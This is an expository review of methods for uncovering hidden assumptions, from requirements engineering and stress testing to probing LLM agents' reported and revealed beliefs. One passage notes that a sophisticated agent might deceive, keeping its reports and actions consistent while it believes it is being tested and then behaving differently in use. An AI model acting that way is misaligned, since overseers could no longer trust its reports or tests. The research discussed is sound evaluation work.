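The researchers tried the tool on software that carries out plans for an experimental NASA Mars rover. In one test they expected it to report that other components must hold a lock before touching a shared variable, but the assumption it produced was weaker. It left out what another component should do if the variable changed while that component held the lock, because nothing else can change the variable during that time. The assumption was correct, but harder to recognise than the rule they expected.

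The other test concerned a fault that a developer suspected but could not demonstrate. The tool derived a requirement that the neighbouring component take a lock before reading a variable and hold it until it had cleared the variable. The design met this requirement, so the suspicion was unfounded. This is useful evidence that the tool can turn a vague worry into a condition developers can check, though it comes from only one system. In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of states. In this test, the model shrank from 524 states to 7 before the computationally demanding step.

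### Why there may be no single weakest assumption

Developers can derive assumptions even before a program exists. Synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from a specification, is impossible if the program's environment can always force a violation. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) shows how to calculate, from such a specification, how the environment would have to behave to make it achievable.

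Their main example comes from hardware design, but a program that pays withdrawals from an exchange could have the same two rules. It must eventually pay after every request. It must not pay in the step after a payment, or in the step after compliance staff send a freeze signal. If the staff send that signal at every step, no program can obey both rules. The obvious remedies differ a good deal:

| Assumption about the staff | Result |
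|---|---|
| They never freeze payments | Sufficient, but a program built on it would ignore freeze signals |
| They always leave another unfrozen step sooner or later | Sufficient, but binds them even when nobody has asked for money |
| They leave an unfrozen step at or after each request | Not sufficient, because a new request can arrive just as the program pays an earlier one, followed by a permanent freeze |
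| They leave an unfrozen step strictly after each request | Sufficient, but binds them even if the program has already paid |
| Strictly after each request, there is an unfrozen step or a payment | Sufficient, and less demanding |

Infinitely many other assumptions would also work. One that Chatterjee and colleagues consider desirable frees the staff from every restriction as soon as the program itself breaks a rule. With "req" for a request, "cancel" for a freeze and "grant" for a payment, it is

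ξ W (ξ ∧ (cancel ∨ grant) ∧ X grant), where ξ = req → X F (¬cancel ∨ grant)

Here X means "in the next step", F "eventually" and W "unless". Few compliance officers could tell from this formula whether their own behaviour would satisfy it. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) also argues that generated assumptions must be simple enough for users to understand and evaluate.

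Sometimes there is no single weakest assumption that guarantees an agent can succeed. Suppose an agent must choose exchange A or exchange B and keep its cash there until a buyer appears at that exchange. Assuming that a buyer will come to A is enough, and so is assuming that one will come to B. The weaker assumption that a buyer will come to at least one of them is not enough, because the agent has to choose before it knows which. A person therefore has to decide which exchange to trust.

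Chatterjee and colleagues also exclude assumptions that the program itself could make false. If the assumption were "the program eventually pays somebody", a program could avoid all its requirements by never paying. Their algorithm treats the program and its surroundings as players in a game. It forbids moves by the surroundings that make success impossible, then requires some of the remaining moves to recur. Finding the smallest set of recurring moves is NP-hard (nobody knows a method that is fast in every case), so the algorithm instead finds a set in which every move is needed.

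### What held in every recorded run

A developer who has neither a model nor a precise goal can start from data. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a tool that records the values a program computes while it runs. Daikon then tries 75 kinds of property, such as a constant value, a range or one variable never exceeding another, and reports those that held throughout as likely invariants. When Ernst and colleagues ran it on a program that stores items in a stack, it reported that no stored item was ever empty. The program had no such rule, and Daikon reported one only because the tests had never stored an empty item.

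Daikon also reads spreadsheet data. Given the oil contract's daily prices from 1983 to 17 April 2020, it would report that the price is above zero. To guard against coincidence, Daikon reports a property only if it would be unlikely to appear by chance in random data. That check would not exclude this property, because 9,250 positive prices in a row are extremely unlikely if negative prices are equally likely. But the prices all came from a single regime, and more years of data from that regime would only have made the result look more certain.

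The developer then has to ask what keeps each property true, which the data cannot answer.

| Likely invariant | What keeps it true | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| The day's highest price is at least its lowest | The definition of the two words | As a law; a violation means bad data |
| The price of oil is above zero | Somebody is always willing to take the oil for nothing | As an accident of the record |
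| A euro costs at least about 1.20 francs (2011 to 2014) | The Swiss central bank's purchases | As a policy that can end on any day |
| The token trades close to a dollar | The issuer's redemptions | As a promise by a party that can fail |

Even a property that holds by accident is informative. Ernst and colleagues note that "x > 0" may hold only because nobody tried zero or a negative number, which tells the developer what input to try next.

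There is good evidence that Daikon works well on code. In *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution*, Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) found that it recovered the known invariants of textbook programs. In a C program that stated none, it discovered some that helped with a modification. In later work on Java programs, an automatic checker could prove over 95% of the properties that Daikon reported, and Daikon found over 90% of those that the checker needed. However, these figures cover only properties of code, and no checker can prove from code an assumption about the world, such as that the price of oil will stay above zero.

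### Starting from the goal: obstacle analysis

A record cannot contain an event that has never happened, but people often know the facts that would make it possible. Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000), in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, show how to use those facts. Let G be a goal and Dom the known facts about the world. An obstacle O is a condition that defeats the goal and could really occur:

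O, Dom ⊨ ¬G, and O does not contradict Dom

To find obstacles, an engineer negates the goal, lists what the goal requires, and negates each requirement. Van Lamsweerde and Letier compare this to Dijkstra's precondition calculus, but the engineer works backwards through statements about the world rather than through a program.

The token lender's program should recover its $60 within a minute whenever a deposit's value falls to $75. Recovery requires that the feed report the fall, that the sell order reach an exchange, that the exchange be trading the token, and that buyers pay at least $60 for the deposit. Negating any of these conditions gives an obstacle. The engineer can then repeat the procedure on each condition. For example, buyers will pay $60 only if other lenders are not selling too much of the same token, and negating that condition gives the crowding problem that hurt the quant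 funds in 2007.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier also offer rules of thumb for people who don't want to write logic. For anything an agent has to monitor, they suggest asking what happens if the information is unavailable, late or wrong. Those questions would have covered Venus's stuck price feed.

They call a list of obstacles complete if the goal is certain to hold once none of them occurs:

¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom ⊨ G

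The completeness of a list of obstacles depends on Dom. An aircraft's wheels turn only if they are out and unblocked and the aircraft is not aquaplaning. An engineer who had never heard of aquaplaning might record in Dom that wheels turn whenever they are out and unblocked. A list of obstacles that omitted aquaplaning would then pass the test. The remedy is to ask specialists what else has to be true for the wheels to turn, which a pilot can answer without reading any code.

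### Starting from the plan: assumption-based planning

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method developed at RAND, a research institute, for the US Army when the end of the Cold War had made forecasts unreliable. Planners start with an existing plan and list the assumptions whose failure would force significant changes. They pick out the ones that a plausible event could break within the planning period. For these they define signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. Then they choose shaping actions, which usually try to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

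Dewar and colleagues suggest two ways to find unstated assumptions. One is to ask what sort of world would make each of the plan's choices right. The lender's program sells at $75 rather than $90, which makes sense only if prices rarely fall by more than a fifth during a sale. The other is to look for failures that the plan doesn't cover. The program contains no instruction for a sale that finds no buyer, so it assumes that every sale will find one.

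Suppose the lender plans a year ahead and worries that the token's issuer might stop redeeming tokens for dollars. The signpost could be a redemption that takes more than a day. As a shaping action, the lender could limit how many tokens it accepts, so that its own sales would not add to a run on the issuer. As a hedge, it could keep cash in reserve and prepare a written procedure for closing the market.

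A signpost should be unambiguous and should not come from someone trying to mislead. By that standard, the Swiss National Bank's reaffirmation of its exchange-rate floor was a poor signpost, and the euro's fall against the dollar was a better one.

When Dewar and colleagues applied the method to a planned Army doctrine, they identified 23 assumptions, only 15 of which were stated in the documents. They printed nine as examples and considered only the unstated ones arguably important. One of these was that American long-range weapons would be effective. This suggests that the most consequential assumptions may be the least likely to be written down, but the researchers were judging their own findings. They acknowledged that nothing done in the short term can "prove" a planning method works, and proposed to judge it by whether planners find it useful. But planners could find a method useful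 and still miss the assumption that later fails. In a later book, Dewar describes the assumptions to look for as "load-bearing" and "vulnerable".

### Starting from ruin: reverse stress testing

A reverse stress test starts with a loss that would destroy the firm and works backward to events that could cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with an event, such as a 30% fall in prices, and calculates the loss. In 2019, the CFTC published a reverse stress test of clearinghouses, the firms that guarantee trades between buyers and sellers.

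Suppose the lender has 100,000 loans of $60 each and $2 million of its own money. It is ruined if it loses an average of $20 per loan. Let d be the fraction by which the price falls between the decision to sell at $75 and the sale itself, and u the share of deposits that it cannot sell at all. The average loss is

u × $60 + (1 − u) × max(0, $60 − $75 × (1 − d))

Setting this equal to $20 gives the combinations that ruin the lender. A lender that can sell every deposit is ruined only if the price falls by about 47% during the sales. If prices fall by no more than a fifth, ruin requires a third of the deposits to be unsellable. A 30% fall together with 24% unsellable deposits also ruins the lender, though it would survive either alone, so a developer who checked one assumption at a time would miss this combination.

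A part of the business that the formula leaves out can also ruin the lender. If the feed sticks at a high price, borrowers can deposit worthless tokens and keep the $60 they borrow each time. At 500 loans a minute, they would take $2 million in 67 minutes, and Venus's team took four hours to notice its stuck feed. The lender therefore needs to know whether it could detect a wrong price and stop lending within an hour.

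The method postpones arguments about whether a disaster is likely until somebody has described it. That helps with beliefs like "oil can't go below zero", because people tend to dismiss the possibility that such a belief is wrong before working out the consequences. The method does not guarantee that anyone will think of the stuck feed, because the arithmetic covers only the causes somebody has put into it.

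### Language models as proposers

Obstacle analysis, assumption-based planning and reverse stress testing all depend on people to suggest what might go wrong. A language model can generate far more possibilities than people in a planning meeting can. Weng and colleagues used one this way to look for missing checks in 40 agent programs.

A model that proposes assumptions can list conditions that do not matter or miss ones that do. False proposals waste reviewers' time, but reviewers can identify them by checking the list. Missed assumptions are harder to measure because they never appear on the list. A low rate of false proposals is therefore weak evidence that the model missed few assumptions.

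Derivation can remove some irrelevant proposals. Suppose a model proposes three doubts about the margin rule: oil might settle below zero, the exchange might change the number of barrels in a contract, and a customer might hold two accounts. The settlement price and the contract size both appear in the weakest precondition for covering a buyer's loss. The number of accounts does not, so the developer can set that doubt aside for this rule, though not for the rest of the system.

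Past failures are a poor test of what a model misses, because its training data may describe them. For example, a model trained on text written after April 2020 can name negative oil prices from memory, even if it could not have predicted them. Developers could instead delete known checks from a working program and count how many the model proposes to restore. This would measure a miss rate, but only for assumptions that some developer had already thought of. To learn about the others, developers would have to record a model's proposals now and compare them with assumptions that fail later.

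## Asking a learned agent what it believes

When a language model sets the margin, Dijkstra's method has no code to analyze. Some of the model's assumptions are in its weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Others arise during a run, in its context, the growing record of instructions, actions and results that it processes before each step. For example, an agent may still be relying on a token price it read forty steps ago. A developer could not have written that assumption down in advance, because it arose during the run.

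Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* that an LLM agent has to keep track of what it doesn't know while also choosing its next action. They gave the tracking to a separate program. In a simulated household, the program starts by giving equal probability to every place an object could be. If a mug could be in any of five cupboards and the agent doesn't find it in the first, the program sets that cupboard's probability to zero and gives the other four 25% each. The agent can then ask the program where the mug might be. Agents with access to these beliefs did better at their tasks.

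Kumar and colleagues wrote the programs by hand for each game, and the updating rule itself contains the assumption that nobody later puts the mug in the first cupboard. Most agents have no such table of beliefs. The most direct way to find out what they believe is to ask the model.

### A question in the middle of a task

A reported belief is the answer a model gives when asked what it thinks is true. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) used reported beliefs to study a common failure in agents that do household tasks described in text. For example, an agent that needs a knife sees one on the countertop, then goes off to search for one. The researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent ignored something it had just observed.

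To find out what the agent believed, they added a yes-or-no question to the end of its history. They did not wait for a written answer. Before a language model produces a word, it gives every possible next word a score, and they compared the scores of "yes" and "no":

belief = [ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)] − [ℓ_yes(∅, q) − ℓ_no(∅, q)]

Here h is the history, q the question and ℓ the score. The difference between two words' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The second bracket repeats the question without the history, which removes any preference for "yes" or "no" that comes from the wording alone.

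Suppose the question is "Is there a knife on the countertop?" and the agent has just seen one. With the history, "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 3.5, a difference of −1.5. Without the history, the scores are 1.0 and 1.5, a difference of −0.5. The belief value is therefore −1.0, so the history has multiplied the odds of "no" by about 2.7, even though it includes the agent seeing the knife.

Wang and colleagues asked the agent for its belief at three points. Before acting, it favored neither outcome. After acting but before receiving the result, it strongly expected the wrong outcome. The result changed its belief only slightly, and on average it still favored the wrong one. They call this belief inertia.

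The agents may overlook the new observation because the history is long. To test this, the researchers cut the history to the last two turns, but belief inertia persisted in 95% of the cases. When they added a correct description of the current state, the agents reported correct beliefs and completed noticeably more of the tasks. This suggests that the stale belief caused many of the failures, although the description also gave the agents the relevant fact in a more convenient form.

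The researchers selected cases in which agents had already ignored what they observed, so the 95% does not measure how often this happens. It does show that giving an agent the right information may not be enough. A trading agent could have the new price in its context and still plan around the old one, in which case a better data feed would not help.

The answers also have to reflect more than the question itself. In 100 sampled cases, Wang and colleagues compared the answers with the reasoning the agent wrote next. The earlier answer agreed 96% of the time when that reasoning implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes". The answers therefore carried information about what the agent was about to write. Both the answers and the reasoning are statements by the model, so their agreement does not establish that either determined its action.

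### Making the agent compare expectation and result

The proposed remedy has three steps: Estimate, Verify and Update. The agent states what it expected its last action to do, compares that with what happened, and writes a short description of the current state. It then chooses its next action based on this description instead of the full history. The token lender's agent might write that it expected the sale to bring in $60, that the exchange reports no buyers, and that the loan is therefore still uncovered.

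Success rates rose by an average of 10.4 percentage points in small models trained to work this way, and by 3.3 points in a larger model, DeepSeek V3.2, that only received instructions to do so. The largest gain was on unfamiliar science tasks, where one three-billion-parameter model went from 13.7% to 45.3%.

More reasoning alone does not explain the benefit. On household tasks, DeepSeek succeeded 49.8% of the time with the three steps. When told to reflect several times instead, it wrote more but succeeded 46.3% of the time.

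Two details of the published instructions could limit the method's use against regime breaks. The model states its expectation in the same reply in which it processes the result, so it can adjust the expectation to fit. Recording the expectation before the agent acts would prevent this. The instructions also tell the model to describe only objects related to its goal. That keeps the description short, but a lending agent with no reason to doubt its price feed might leave out the feed's state.

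### Whether the report explains the action

An accurate report is of little use if the agent acts on something else. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved in that direction. Three examples from 3,194 decisions can't show how common this is. But the researchers also tracked the model's reported beliefs as it reasoned, and changes in those beliefs did not consistently explain changes in its preferred move.

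Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a general test. They describe a case to the model and ask for the probability that some fact is true. In a separate context, so that the first answer cannot influence the second, they describe the same case and ask for a decision. They then compare both with the truth, which the model never sees. If a is the action, θ the truth and p the reported probability, the report is complete only if

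a ⊥ θ | p

This means that, once somebody knows p, learning the action tells them nothing more about the truth.

The condition holds for any agent whose choices depend on the case only through its belief. If such an agent holds the same belief about two cases, it has the same chance of taking each action in both, whether it is cautious or reckless, and even if it chooses partly at random. The researchers therefore don't need to know the agent's preferences.

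For example, suppose an agent decides which tokens a lender should accept as security. In one context it estimates the probability that a token's issuer will suspend redemptions within a year, and in another it accepts or refuses the token. It reports 20% for 100 different tokens, and a year later the results are as follows:

| Decision | Tokens | Redemptions suspended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
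| Accepted | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| Refused | 50 | 16 | 32% |

The reports look excellent, because 20 of the 100 issuers did suspend redemptions. But somebody would also need to see the agent's decisions to pick out the riskier tokens, because the reports were the same for all of them. The agent must have responded to something that its reported number did not reflect, such as a rumour about an issuer's reserves. If the reports had been complete, both shares would have been close to 20%.

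The size of the gap can also be measured. Predicting 20% for every token gives a mean squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Predicting 8% for accepted tokens and 32% for refused ones gives

(0.08 × 0.92 + 0.32 × 0.68) / 2 = 0.1456

which is 9% lower. Yamin and colleagues used the same kind of percentage to estimate how much a model's reports left out.

The study tested four models from 2025 on four medical tasks, with 200 cases in each task. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The table shows how much prediction error falls when the model's decision is added to its reported probability, so a higher figure means a less complete report.

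| Model | Heart disease | Crying child | Child with fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | about 30% | 15.2% |
| Average | 16.3% | 5.2% | 2.1% | 7.7% | |

A negative figure means adding the decision made the predictions slightly worse. A more sensitive statistical test found some leftover information in all 16 combinations, but the reduction in error was clearly above zero in only eight. Correcting the reported probabilities for systematic overconfidence or underconfidence did not make them complete, and it would not have helped with the tokens either.

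The results depended heavily on the subject. All four models' reports on heart disease left something out. For diabetes, three models' reports left out almost nothing, while Llama's left out more than any model's did on any other subject. A developer therefore can't assume that a model whose reports are reliable for one kind of question will be reliable for another.

An agent can also pass without having any beliefs. If it reports random numbers and acts at random, its actions are unrelated to the truth, so the condition holds. Yamin and colleagues therefore also required that, as the reported probability rises, the agent shift towards actions that are worth more if the fact is true. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this requirement, six were borderline, and one, Llama on children with fever, failed.

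Passing both parts shows only that, on the cases tested, the agent is indistinguishable from a roughly rational one that believes what it reports. The researchers note that this would not rule out deliberate deception by a sufficiently sophisticated agent. It is especially important to know whether the agent believes it is being tested, because it could then keep its reports and actions consistent during the test and behave differently in use.

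A more basic limit for regime breaks is that the test needs many cases in which the truth is known. A lender could run it on questions about ordinary defaults, but not on whether the Swiss National Bank would drop its floor, since that happened only once.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models about cases involving kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 different questions about every case, some asking for probabilities and others for decisions, including bets. Smolin and Wilder then predicted the models' decisions from their probability answers, and vice versa. For highly capable models, the predictions usually ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, but they were much worse for weaker models.

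Smolin and Wilder conclude that stated probabilities are a fairly good measure of the beliefs a capable model acts on. They also find that a model's beliefs change meaningfully while it reasons. A developer should therefore ask the agent when it makes the decision, using a copy of that run's context, since an answer from a fresh conversation may describe a belief the agent no longer holds.

### Spending steps to check beliefs

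A model can accurately report its belief, act on it and still be wrong because the world has changed since the model last observed it. In *Ask the World Before Acting*, Song and Cai (2026) let an agent check its beliefs against its surroundings during a task. The agent keeps a table of beliefs, such as which software tools are loaded, where objects are and which routes are open. Some of these facts change during the run without notice. A check gives the agent the true value of one entry but takes a step that the agent could have used for the task. In the main experiments, the agent had 30 steps and could make at most seven checks.

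Song and Cai compared seven ways of deciding what to check:

| Policy | What the agent checks |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Random | An entry picked at random |
| Periodic | Entries on a fixed schedule |
| Self-reported uncertainty | The belief that the model is least sure of |
| Score | The belief with the highest total for its importance, its role in the next action, the model's estimate of how long it has gone unchecked, and the model's uncertainty |
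| Score with a judge | As above, but a second language model can overrule the choice |
| Oracle | A belief that the researchers know is wrong |

The score did better than the fixed schedule. In tasks that required a series of tools, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end, compared with 31.3% under periodic checks. In tasks about places and objects, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%.

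The evidence that checking beats not checking is weaker. Song and Cai report that, in the tasks about places, the agent that checked what it was least sure of was 3.9 percentage points more accurate than one that made no checks. But the accuracy they report for the agent that checked differs between two comparisons by more than 3.9 points.

The model's own uncertainty was a poor guide to which beliefs needed checking. Removing it from the score in the tool tasks raised the share of correct beliefs from 43.1% to 48.8%. In the largest audit, about 92% of the beliefs the model held with at least 70% confidence were wrong, and an agent that checks only what it doubts would miss these errors.

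More accurate beliefs did not mean more completed tasks. Without the uncertainty term, the agent spent too many steps checking, and its success rate fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. Song and Cai also tried a version that dropped both the model's self-reports and used only a belief's importance and its role in the next action. This version had the most accurate beliefs, at 49.1%, and completed 15.9% of tasks, which is not clearly different from 20.5%. A lending agent designed this way would confirm that its price feed is current before every sale, whatever confidence the model reported in the price.

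These experiments used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, and current models may judge their own uncertainty much better. But part of the problem does not depend on ability. If a price changes while the agent is doing something else, nothing in its context records the change, so even a very capable model can lower its confidence only on the general grounds that prices of this kind tend to go out of date.

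### Assumptions for which nobody has a question

All these methods require someone to name the belief first. Wang and colleagues wrote their questions after they knew which observation the agent had ignored, and the agent in Song and Cai's experiments could check only what already had an entry in its table. To catch the failure at Venus, a developer would have had to ask whether the feed still reported the price at which people were trading. A developer who did not know about the feed's built-in floor would have had little reason to ask.

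A developer can instead ask the open question "What are you assuming?" Nobody can tell from the answer which assumptions are missing, as with other lists from language models.

Even a well-chosen question can produce a misleading answer. The agent that owned tokens had sold perpetual futures to protect itself against a fall in their price. If a developer asks whether the exchange can close the futures, a model that has seen the exchange's rules in training may correctly answer yes. But it may not have used this fact when it decided how many tokens to hold, and the question may have brought the fact into its reasoning for the first time.

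A developer can test for this by running the same decision twice, once with the question in the agent's context and once without. If the agent holds fewer tokens with the question in context, it probably wasn't accounting for the rule without it. If its decision stays the same, it may have allowed for the rule all along, or it may know the rule and ignore it, as gpt-oss-20b did with the walls.

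## Inferring beliefs from behaviour and from a model's internals

Developers can also infer an agent's beliefs from its choices, without asking it. These revealed beliefs come from the decisions developers care about, whereas the beliefs an agent reports may have little to do with those decisions. But one decision usually fits several beliefs, because an agent's choices depend on its goals as well as its beliefs.

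### One choice, several beliefs

Suppose the token lender's agent is considering a token whose issuer might suspend redemptions. A loan earns r dollars of interest if the issuer keeps paying. If the issuer suspends, the agent counts that as a loss of L dollars, which may exceed the money actually lost if the agent is cautious. If p is the agent's probability of a suspension, it lends only when

(1 − p) · r > p · L, or r > L · p / (1 − p)

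Suppose one agent puts the chance of suspension at 10% and counts it as a loss of $63, so it lends only for more than $7 of interest (63 × 1/9). Another puts the chance at 2% and the loss at $343, so it also lends only for more than $7 (343 × 1/49). The two agents make the same decision at every interest rate. If p is the chance an agent assigns to suspension and L is the loss it counts, a developer who varies only the interest can learn the threshold L · p / (1 − p) but can't determine p from it.

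The developer can tell them apart with a different kind of task, by offering each agent a choice between two bets that pay the same $100. One pays if the issuer suspends within a year, and the other pays if a random draw with a 5% chance comes up. Because the prize is the same, an agent should take the bet it thinks is more likely to win, however cautious it is. The first agent bets on the suspension and the second on the draw. Repeating the offer with other percentages narrows down how likely each agent thinks a suspension is.

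This fails if the agent has another stake in the event. An agent that has lent against the token may want $100 most when the issuer suspends, and would then take the bet as insurance. Yamin and colleagues point out a more general limit. If an agent's preferences can depend on every detail of a case, any behaviour is consistent with the agent having no beliefs. It might refuse a token, for example, just because it dislikes that token. Developers therefore have to assume something about an agent's goals before they can infer its beliefs from its choices.

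### Recovering a probability from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent determine a model of its surroundings. They assumed a world with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The probability that an action leads from one state to another is fixed, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state eventually and another immediately afterwards, or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

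The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal of depth up to n, it must satisfy a regret bound:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds)

With δ = 0.2, for example, it must succeed at least 80% as often as the best possible agent. Let p be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem says that anyone who can query the agent can calculate an estimate p̂ with

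|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate improves as the agent makes fewer mistakes or can handle longer goals.

The procedure uses bets with equal prizes. Suppose each of an agent's sell orders has a 0.8 probability of finding a buyer within a minute. The developer gives the agent a goal that requires placing ten orders and can be met in two ways. Starting with action A, the agent succeeds when at most k of the orders find a buyer within a minute, and starting with action B, it succeeds when more than k do. The developer then raises k and watches which action the agent takes first.

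| k | Chance that at most k orders sell | Chance that more than k sell | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.1% | 87.9% | B |
| 7 | 32.2% | 67.8% | B |
| 8 | 62.4% | 37.6% | A |
| 9 | 89.3% | 10.7% | A |

The agent switches to A at k = 8, so the estimate is 8/10, or 0.8. Ten orders make a goal of depth 21, with one step for the first action and two for each order. For an agent that makes no mistakes, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.13. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate could also switch at 9, but not at 7 or 10, so the estimate would be 0.8 or 0.9.

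Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

As stated, the theorem recovers the true probability, because a competent agent's choices have to fit the world. Developers looking for hidden assumptions are more interested in agents whose beliefs are wrong. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own world model if the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. If buyers withdraw and the true probability falls to 0.3, an agent that still switches at k = 8 is acting as if the probability were 0.8.

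The developer must also know the agent's goal, because this procedure infers a world model from actions and a goal. By comparison, planning derives actions from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from actions and a world model. If training has made the agent avoid action B for some unrelated reason, the procedure will lead the developer to infer that the agent expects few orders to sell.

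### What the theorem leaves out

The procedure handles rare events poorly, which is a serious gap because many hidden assumptions are that something never happens. Suppose the price has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling by more than a fifth in any minute. Over ten minutes there is a 99% chance that it never does, so the best agent chooses "at most zero" at k = 0. The procedure then returns an estimate of zero, just as it would for an agent that thinks such a fall is impossible. The two agents would first choose differently at 693 attempts, which requires a goal of depth 1,387.

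Short-sighted agents reveal even less. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent has goals only about the next state, nobody can recover any of the probabilities from its choices. For example, an agent that sends each order to the exchange more likely to fill it needs only to rank the exchanges, so it makes the same choice whether their chances are 51% and 50% or 99% and 1%.

The original theorem also assumes that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that condition for agents with δ below one half and extends the result to partly observed worlds. The guarantee is weaker for agents that act at random. In the sell-order example with δ = 0.2, the largest possible error rises from 0.14 to 0.34.

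*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) explains that if an agent isn't told which environment it is in, its knowledge of that environment has to be in its memory of what it has seen. A developer would therefore need a copy with the same history, both to offer the bets and to ask the questions about reported beliefs.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of imperfect agents, any bound with δ below 1 fails on some sufficiently long goal. The paper proposes certifying one transition at a time, focusing on steps that many plans depend on, such as logging in to a website. The algorithm takes the true probability of the transition as an input, so a developer can use it to check an agent's belief against a probability the developer already knows, but not to settle a question on which the developer is also mistaken.

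The most important condition for regime breaks is that the probabilities never change. An agent can achieve every goal in a stable market by knowing that order volume and price move together, without knowing which drives the other. Knowing which drives the other matters when something changes one of them directly. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. Success at many goals before a break is therefore limited evidence about what the agent will do after it.

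### Good routes from an incoherent map

Developers can test an implicit world model more directly if they know the true one. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did this with the streets of Manhattan, which they mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on directions for trips between points where real taxi rides began and ended. Each example gave a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "east". They trained one model on shortest routes, another on approximately shortest routes, and a third on random walks.

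A legal next turn is weak evidence that a model has learned the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They therefore checked whether the models treated different routes to the same place alike. Two routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination should allow the same continuations. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

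| Training routes | Next turn legal | Score for treating the same place alike | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns changed | 10% changed | 50% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Approximately shortest | about 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Without detours, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible, but changing one turn in a hundred ruined almost a third of them. A developer who tested the model only on ordinary trips would have had no reason to suspect this.

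When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Random mistakes did not explain this, because routes from the true map with the same rate of errors produced a much better reconstruction. But this model coped best with detours, so an incoherent reconstruction does not always mean that an agent will fail. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) suggests that the model may contain a good map but have faulty mechanisms for locating itself on it. Outputs alone are not enough to tell whether the map or those mechanisms are at fault.

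The random-walk model's training data included trips that went in unhelpful directions and continued from there. The other two models were trained only on efficient trips, much as an agent trained on years of calm trading has never had to recover when it couldn't find a buyer.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A later test, which Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call an inductive bias probe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examines how a model extends what it has learned to a new task. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way instead of another. The researchers retrain copies of a model on many small, artificial datasets whose answers depend only on the true state of the world. If the model organises its knowledge around that state, it should give matching answers for inputs that share a state and tell different states apart. Despite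 its name, the probe does not read the model's activations.

Researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). They then retrained copies on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with answers calculated from the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for similar ones.

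The researchers also trained the model to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they applied the same search to a program that had the true state, they recovered Newton's law every time.

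In one study, models trained to predict moves in the board game Othello tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves. Training rewarded accurate predictions, and distinguishing such boards would have done little to improve them. A trading agent may likewise fail to distinguish a live price feed from a frozen one if both called for the same action throughout its training.

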